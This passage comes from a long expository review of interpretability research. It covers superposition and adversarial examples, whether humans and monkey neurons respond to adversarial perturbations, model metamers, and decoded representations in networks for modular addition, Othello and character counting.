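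### Adversarial training sometimes adds features

If superposition were the whole explanation, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate a layer's number of effective features:

*F* = *e*^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total activity. Four equally active features give *F* = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

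Adversarial training increased *F* in small networks that distinguished two classes, in some cases doubling it, but reduced *F* by up to 60% in those that distinguished ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers. Wider networks gained more features. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, whereas one without it has to drop some.

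This may be compatible with what Gorton and Lewis found, because their ResNet18s may have been short of capacity for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The two groups also measured superposition differently, and Bereska and colleagues warn that their measure is better for comparing networks than for counting features. But if a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, the amount of superposition cannot by itself determine how vulnerable the network is.

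### Dropping seventy fragile features

Elimadi (August 2026) proposed in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network give up the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, which leaves fewer features to store.

Elimadi used toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, like those of Gorton and Lewis, but decided in advance which features would be fragile. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. At each of four levels of feature rarity, adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features. At the two levels where features were rarest, ordinary training dropped none.

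The experiment almost guaranteed this perfect match. "Non-robust" here means only faint. The attack could change an input by a total of about 1, roughly five times the largest value a faint feature could have, so the adversary could easily erase or fake any of them. The training objective also squares errors, so the same proportional error adds 900 times as much to the loss for a strong feature as for a faint one. Elimadi chose the four levels of rarity from the range in which adversarial training had already dropped more features.

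The network's task was to reconstruct its input, so no feature predicted a label, and the faint features only loosely resemble non-robust ones. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting is also far simpler than a real classifier. A large network has many layers and thousands of dimensions, and nobody has a list of its features to check the dropped ones against. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it operates in large networks. Deep layers gained features in Bereska and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the mechanism isn't a general rule.

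### Whether the faint patterns are only a by-product

Gorton and Lewis's account is partly compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, although its title suggests a rival explanation. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful, non-robust feature broadly enough to include a network's "frog" reading, including its interference, even if every feature that contributes to the reading is familiar.

Researchers still disagree about whether adversarial noise acts only on features that people would recognize. If superposition competes with the earlier explanation, the noise slightly changes how strongly the network represents familiar features such as fur, grass and wheels, and only the encoding is foreign. Someone who knew the features and their directions could translate the noise completely. If superposition instead completes the earlier explanation, as Elimadi assumes, the network also stores patterns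 that people have no name for, and these share its dimensions with the familiar features.

The experiment with mislabelled photographs is the hardest one to explain on the by-product view. A new network learned to recognise real frogs from the alterations, so the alterations must have had something in common with real frogs. Interference could account for this if the new network arranged its features in much the same way as the original. An altered photograph of a dog would then produce a high "frog" reading in the new network as well, and the network could learn to rely on that reading. A real frog would produce the same reading through its ordinary, visible features.

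Separately trained networks can arrange features in the same way when the features are correlated. When features in the toy data of Stevinson and colleagues occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When features tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations linked all the features, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Features in photographs are also correlated (fur tends to come with ears), and the vision transformers arranged their classes consistently across training runs. Accidental differences in arrangement could also explain Nakkiran's results, because an attack that exploits one network's accidental arrangement should not fool other networks or be useful for training them.

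But none of these researchers repeated the mislabelling experiment with a toy network whose features were all known. If a new network learned the right classes there, the original result could be explained without unnamed patterns. Another useful test would be to find out what the roughly 225 extra features that became active in ResNet18's last stage respond to, since Gorton and Lewis only reported their number. Interference is a proven cause of some adversarial examples in small networks. It is plausible but untested that interference also accounts for the faint patterns in photographs, so it is too early to replace the earlier account with superposition.

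### Patterns that the network itself creates

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argued that researchers had overlooked artefacts, a third possibility between real patterns and noise. An artefact is a regular pattern produced by the way an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. A lens flare, for example, carries information about a light source's position and brightness, but it is not part of the scene, and its appearance depends on the lens.

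Buckner also gives a personal example. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one particular forest on sunny days, probably because of the flickering light. The jagged blind spot they caused perfectly predicted being in that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest. Similarly, a pattern that predicts "frog" doesn't have to be a property of frogs.

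A pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot, and those contrasts may matter in a mating display. Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as "green before a certain time or blue after it". Until that time, every green emerald fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", and Goodman found no difference in the definitions that would justify preferring "green". Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust familiar categories but no reason to reject unfamiliar ones, which might be more useful in fields such as protein folding.

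Artefacts can also be useful once people understand what causes them. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump, it overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot helps locate the jump but misleads about its height. Early image generators produced checkerboard patterns, which researchers learned to reduce after tracing them to the spacing of one operation in the network.

Interference fits Buckner's description of an artefact. In the triangle example, a tree reading of −0.2 before ReLU shows that a dog or a car is present. Someone who knows the three directions can use that number, but others may mistake it for information about trees. On the by-product view, therefore, the faint patterns are artefacts of storage. The toy models provide the kind of causal explanation that Buckner wanted.

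Buckner suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real features. One is to find out which design choices produce the artefacts. Stevinson and colleagues did this in their toy task, where attacks stopped working once each class had its own dimension. Nobody can yet do the same in a large network.

Another approach is to apply many methods to the same data and put more trust in features that keep reappearing. By this standard the evidence is mixed. Several architectures learned the faint patterns when trained with labels, but Li and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful in training without labels. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than it seems. When the data was correlated, separately trained toy networks arranged their features in the same way and so had the same interference, much as cameras with similar lenses produce similar flares. A convincing comparison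 would need networks that store features in different ways, and Buckner recognises that researchers must know what produces an artefact before they know what to vary.

The last test is to alter the pattern and see whether the thing itself changes. Treating the migraine would not change the forest, but if altering a pattern in a protein changes how it folds, the pattern is probably not an artefact. The test works less well for photographs. Editing the legs in a picture of a frog does not change the frog, so a strict version of the test would count even legs as artefacts. Changing how the picture is made and read would be more informative. If a pattern comes from the frog's skin, it should survive a change of camera. If it comes from how one network stores its features, it should disappear when a network that stores them differently reads the same photograph.

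## Whether people respond to the patterns that fool machines

Researchers have found that the patterns that fool machines have a real but small influence on people. They used tests more sensitive than asking people to name what they see, because someone who correctly calls the altered panda a panda might still have registered the noise, and their answer would not reveal it.

### Guessing the machine's label

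In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Four of the eight experiments used 48 abstract patterns that an algorithm had evolved until AlexNet labelled each as a familiar object, such as a bagel. The others used coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures.

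When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, 98% of them picked the machine's label more often than chance. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% still beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these figures are a poor measure of how often people agreed with the machine. Random guessing among 48 labels matches the machine on one of the 48 patterns on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing, as did half of the people with exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would have counted as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of matches.

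| Pictures | Choice offered | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight pictures for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
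| Altered digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured objects | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

People chose the network's label more often than chance in every experiment, but often for unremarkable reasons. A few patterns simply look like the labelled object, such as a chain-link fence. With others, people could rule out labels by colour or shape. One pattern labelled "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve, so the label is easy to pick when the alternatives are random. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Across ten patterns, competing labels like these reduced agreement with the network from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network's confidence in its labels had been over 99%, with a thousand labels available.

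Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static images, and people did not match any of them to the network's label more often than chance. Forced-choice results like these are hard to interpret because a lucky guess looks the same as recognition. The experiment in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore includes a "Cannot tell" button.

Most of these pictures are unlike the faintly altered photographs that Ilyas and colleagues used. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, even in a forced choice. They suggested that the reason might be the limits of human eyesight rather than human concepts, since some changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also make mistakes after changes of colour or pose that anyone can see.

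### Small changes to photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested people on altered photographs. They designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which is noticeable but usually doesn't change what an unhurried viewer sees. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupted their visual processing of it. They chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

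People made more mistakes on the altered photographs. To check that the noise was not just spoiling the pictures, the researchers also added it upside down, which barely affected the networks. People made fewer mistakes with the flipped noise, by 4 to 9 percentage points according to a later analysis. In another control, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted label more than half the time, but this bias was statistically significant only when they answered quickly. By comparison, the alterations fooled two other networks, which had not been used to make them, on 57 to 89% of images.

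Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, pointed out that noise this strong might still hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped noise falls elsewhere and leaves them visible. They therefore used changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels and gave people unlimited time. People saw two differently altered copies of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat.

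In the best-controlled version, two copies of a photograph were altered towards different objects, neither of which was in the photograph. One copy of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people were asked to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted copy would give the same answer to both questions and show no bias overall. Averaged over the four sizes of change, the 389 participants chose the copy that matched the question about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

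With changes of only 2 levels, people made the choice the networks predicted on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to create the changes made the predicted choice on 85.3%. Relative to the 50% expected by chance, the effect on people was less than a tenth as large as the effect on that network. Inattentive participants would bring the human figure closer to 50%, but the researchers consider that a minor factor.

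Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Edges may be among these regularities. When people compared images altered using transformers with images altered using convolutional networks, they more often found the transformer version closer to the target. The transformer alterations had more structure along edges, but edge strength predicted people's choices only weakly (a correlation of 0.16).

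This is some evidence against the view that the noise only exploits how networks store features. If it did, we would have little reason to expect it to push people in the same direction. But the researchers made the noise using several networks at once and required it to keep working after rotation and rescaling. That procedure favours whatever the networks have in common, so noise made for a single network may affect people much less.

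### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

The visual system may react strongly to an altered image even when the alteration has only a weak effect on people's choices. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex while the animal looked at altered photographs.

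The usual method for designing the alterations requires access to every connection in the system under attack, which researchers don't have for a brain. Guo and colleagues instead trained a network to predict how each site would respond, designed alterations that should change its prediction, and showed them to the monkey. They retrained the network on the real responses and repeated the process over six days. The network was still an imperfect copy of the brain, so stronger alterations probably exist, and the measured sensitivity is a minimum.

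They compared the monkey's sites with units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, dividing each change in response by how much that site or unit normally varied between photographs. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks.

The changes were small. On the scale Guo and colleagues used, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73. The sites responded even to changes of length 1, which people detected 51% of the time when guessing would give 50%. (The 2-level changes that shifted people's choices come to about 3 on this scale, and the 32-level ones to 48.7.)

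Each site also responded more strongly to some categories than to others, but a change of length 4 was enough, on average, to make a picture from its least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its most preferred. At length 10, the sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories, yet the altered pictures usually did not look like those categories. A neuron that responds to faces in ordinary photographs may therefore be no more reliable at detecting faces than a unit labelled "tree" in an image network is at detecting trees.

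Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception seems stable even though individual neurons are sensitive. Later processing may correct the neurons' errors, or perception may be less stable than people assume. The experiments on people make the second explanation less plausible, at least for the alterations they tested, because viewers with enough time rarely misnamed the pictures.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) extends the comparison to human brain scans, from regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. In networks trained to be robust, but not in standard networks, the directions of sensitivity to tiny image changes resembled those in the brain.

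### Pictures that only the network treats as the same

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for pictures that a network treats as equivalent but people do not, the opposite of adversarial examples. They called these pictures model metamers, after metamers, which are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

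To make a metamer of an elephant photograph, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations at one layer matched the photograph's. Ilyas and colleagues had built their robust training set in a similar way, but started from another photograph. If the activations match at one layer, they also match at every later one, because later layers receive only that layer's output. Suppose a layer keeps only the average of two pixels. The pairs (2, 8) and (5, 5) both become 5, and the rest of the network cannot distinguish them.

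People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised those made from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. They recognised fewer of those made from deeper layers, and for the last layers of ten standard image networks their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%). Many of these pictures looked like noise, although the network classified them as "elephant", for example, as confidently as it did the original photograph. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks that recognise spoken words.

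Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not, so the benefit came from the adversary's choice of changes. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs, and among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. A network can be robust, meaning that it does not separate pictures that people consider the same, and still merge pictures that people consider different.

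In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) used an easier test. People judged whether such a picture looked more like the original photograph or the noise it started from. They chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet50 and 5.3% of the time for a standard one.

That result depended on how the researchers searched. Nanda and colleagues added a term to the search that rewarded pictures for looking different from the original, as measured by an automatic stand-in for human judgement. They then found badly mismatched pictures for almost every network, including the adversarially trained ones. An ordinary search may therefore return recognisable metamers from a network that also has many unrecognisable ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also tested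 people online and reached the conclusion in its title.

Metamers also show that a label can be incomplete. The label "elephant" for a late layer's activation correctly describes the photograph, but a picture in which nobody would see an elephant can produce the same activation. The label therefore fails the response test on metamers, although it passes on photographs.

Much of this mismatch is specific to individual networks. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the others, and most of the metamers that people could not recognise were also unrecognisable to other networks. This fits the finding that the dimensions people understand are mostly those that many networks share.

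People might also treat some different inputs as the same when other systems can tell them apart, which would make the comparison less unfavourable to networks. Nobody can directly compute such inputs, called metamers, for a brain, though *MAME* describes a search for them guided by people's perceptual judgements. Feather and colleagues think a recognition system can avoid these idiosyncratic metamers, because changing a network's training or design removed many of them.

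### Influence without a concept

A person who picks the right omelette on only 52% of trials does not have a concept, in Freiesleben's sense, of the pattern that influenced the choice. Nothing in the experiment suggests that she could point to the pattern or predict its effect on another picture.

A forced choice can detect information that barely affects people's normal behaviour, much as a probe can detect information in a layer that barely affects a network's normal behaviour. People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them simply to classify single altered pictures, even with changes of 16 levels. The same kind of pattern can determine a standard network's answer.

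Zhou and Firestone draw a related distinction between looking like a dog, as a cloud can, and appearing to be one. A classifier has to output a label, so its output cannot show this difference. This may explain some of the strange labels given to abstract patterns, where no label is correct. It explains less about altered photographs, because the correct label was available and the network gave a different one.

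People might be able to learn the patterns, which would then count as unnamed concepts. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, accuracy rose over the eight trials. But the same eight pictures were on the screen each time, so people may have improved by ruling out those they had already used. Elsayed and colleagues note that people see no meaningful structure in the panda noise even when it is magnified, so making the patterns visible is not enough by itself. A better test would give people many magnified examples, with feedback after each answer, then check whether they could identify the patterns in new photographs.

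## Two small networks with unfamiliar codes that were deciphered

Two small networks, one that adds numbers and one that predicts moves in the board game Othello, use unfamiliar codes to store things people understand. Once researchers learned to read each code, they could predict what deleting or changing part of it would do. Nobody has yet translated the faint patterns that fool image classifiers, which are much larger networks.

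### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. It became nearly perfect on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Since it had never seen those pairs, it must by then have had a general method.

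The method works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because clocks add modulo 12. If 12 is at 0° and each hour adds 30°, then 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or one o'clock.

The network stores each number as a point on a circle, with the cosine and sine of its angle as coordinates. To add two angles, it combines the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

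cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On the clock, 10 is the point (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is the point (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5×0 − (−0.87)×1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87×0 + 0.5×1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is 1 on the clock, the correct answer for 10 + 3.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the computed point. The right answer scores 1, but on a single circle its neighbours score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. A second circle, on which each hour adds 150° instead of 30°, puts neighbouring hours far apart.

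| Hours from the right answer | Score on first circle | Score on second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now scores half as much as the right one.

For addition modulo 113, the network uses several circles, each with its own whole number *k*, called a frequency. It places the number *a* at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113 and 2π is a full turn. The score of a possible answer *c* is approximately

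score(*c*) = Σ *α*ₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *α*ₖ is the weight of each circle. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. For any other, the waves are out of step and partly cancel. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If their weights were equal, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

This code would be very hard to read one unit at a time. On the circle for frequency 42, the numbers run in the order 0, 35, 70, 105, 27. Someone who listed the numbers that activate a unit tuned to that part of the circle would see nothing in common among them.

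### Deleting frequencies

The five-frequency formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error became much larger. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the error by 70%. In the hidden layer, the five frequencies correspond to ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the error, and removing only those directions made the network worse than random guessing.

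For the behaviour test, this evidence is more complete than the evidence from switching off tree units in an image generator, because the description covers nearly everything the network needs, and what it leaves out slightly hurt the network's performance. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the task was very simple.

### Other networks, other methods

Similar networks can solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They varied the strength of attention, the step that sets how much information a transformer takes from each input. Networks with strong attention tended to use the clock method, while those with weak or fixed attention tended to average the two points instead of adding their angles.

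On a clock, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on one line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the thin slice of the circle that contains the midpoint, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza. It fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In the formula, each circle's score gains an extra factor:

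|cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The factor is 0 for two numbers that are opposite each other on a circle. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4%. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

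Clock and pizza networks both store numbers on circles, so it would be impossible to tell which method a network uses from the stored numbers alone. Many networks had no clear circles. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer passed a strict test for circular codes, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

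*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different methods are versions of one procedure. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes this procedure as an approximation of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders, as in the earlier example of a person's age. Together, the circles narrow the possible answers down to one.

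Multiplication modulo 113 seemed to need a much messier code. Earlier researchers who looked for waves in networks that had learned it found every frequency, with no small set standing out. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. In modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves 5 when divided by 7.

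With the numbers in their usual order, the code looked like noise, and none of the 512 hidden units followed a single frequency. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the units each followed a single frequency. The network had apparently converted multiplication into addition and then used the clock method. The pattern appeared in about 80% of training runs with different starting weights. Nguyen examined patterns in the weights and activations but made no deletions like those of Nanda and colleagues, so the evidence is weaker on the behaviour test.

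### Reading an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each square, and had to predict a legal next move. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

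After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that started with one particular opening made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. Each probe predicted from the network's activations whether a given square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, making only slightly fewer errors than they did on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks, did very well. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

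In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried the linear probe again on the same network. This time they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

| Researchers | Probe | Categories | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
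| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The categories matter so much because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums. If 1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and 1 for black to move and −1 for white to move, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum reproduces this product, but a nonlinear probe can compute it. A linear probe can still identify the empty squares, which make up about half the board on average over a game. If it can only guess the colour of the discs on the other half, it will be wrong on about a quarter of all squares, which is close to what both groups found.

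The categories "mine" and "yours" also suit the task, since the rules are the same for both players. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a sequence. Some of them took information only from every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

Both groups tested whether the network uses this representation. They altered the activations so that one square appeared to have changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an intervention, the network averaged about 2.7 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, which reduced the average to 0.12 errors. Their method also worked on boards that could never occur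 in a real game, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg simply added the direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer, which reduced the average to 0.10 errors. When they added the direction for "empty" to erase a disc, the average was 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for Li and colleagues' method.

The nonlinear probe had therefore already passed the response and behaviour tests, even though its description of the code was needlessly complicated. Passing them is good evidence that a network represents something, but weaker evidence that researchers have found the simplest way to read it.

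Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg warn against projecting preconceptions onto a network, and they doubt that a feature always has one natural description. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law.

The board representation does not explain everything the network does. Late in a game, the network often makes correct predictions in an earlier layer than the one where it has a complete and correct board, and the probe becomes less accurate. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest the network also uses shortcuts when few squares are empty, such as checking whether an empty square has the player's own discs around it, but they did not identify these shortcuts. Changing the board representation late in the game still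 changed the network's predictions, so the network had not stopped using it.

Other networks also learn to represent the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy, and that their features were similar.

### Counting characters along a curve

The addition and Othello networks each had a single task, and the researchers knew in advance what information it required. A general language model is harder to interpret. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters the line contains and how many it can hold, then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. But it receives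 text as numbered chunks, without character counts.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. A linear probe also predicts the count well, accounting for 98.5% of its variation. That result alone could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

A twisting curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct while all the activations stay about the same size. A straight line would be a poor code for 150 counts because the largest counts would need enormous activations to keep neighbours distinct.

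The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. In a simplified version, the curve is a flat circle on which each character adds 2°. If a line of 50 characters has 42 so far, the width is at 100° and the count is at 84°. An attention head that rotates the count by 16° lines the two up, so their dot product is largest when eight characters remain. The same rotation works for a count of 72 on a line of 80. If the counts lay along a straight line instead, the dot product would keep growing with the count rather than peak near the end of the line of text. The addition network uses the same method when it scores answers by the cosine of a difference.

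The real curve is more complicated, and the model uses several such heads with different offsets because one alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. In later layers, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the part of the activation that held the count with the average for a different count. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Deleting the count had a large effect only where the next item was a line break.

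They also used the mechanism to cause an error. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. A few were as disruptive as "@@", and most of those are also common in code.

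The researchers' first attempt, which used probes, failed because they had not separated the current count from the line width, had assumed the representation was a straight line, and had not expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. A set of 10 million features that an algorithm had extracted without human labels helped, but dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with known line widths.

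The number of characters in a line was hard to find even though everyone understands it. Gurnee and colleagues think describing a curve in this way is straightforward when the underlying quantity is known, but much harder for complex concepts that do not correspond to a simple number.

Later work has looked for the same code in other models. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in one model's character-count representation, and for 73% after extra training on line breaks. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. It also documented cases where automatically written labels fail to describe the features that track position.

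### Circles of months and weekdays

Language models also store the months of the year on a circle, and historical years along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these shapes to the text that models learn from. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the researchers proved that this regularity produces a circle in simple models of word meaning. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentions two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to explain why some models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. If these accounts are right, a code that looks strange can still follow from a structure people already know.

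The shape also affects what a model does. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gradually changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, from those for one day of the week to those for another. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they followed a straight line instead, the answer jumped between nonadjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

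Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the same Llama model answers questions about months by ordinary addition, rather than by moving around the circle as the addition network does. When asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. When they copied it from the August question, the model tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. The sum was often right even when the model had named the wrong month.

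The sum is also represented on circles, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12. This fits earlier work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, which *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reviews. They found that three mid-sized language models store whole numbers on a helix that repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and use it to add.

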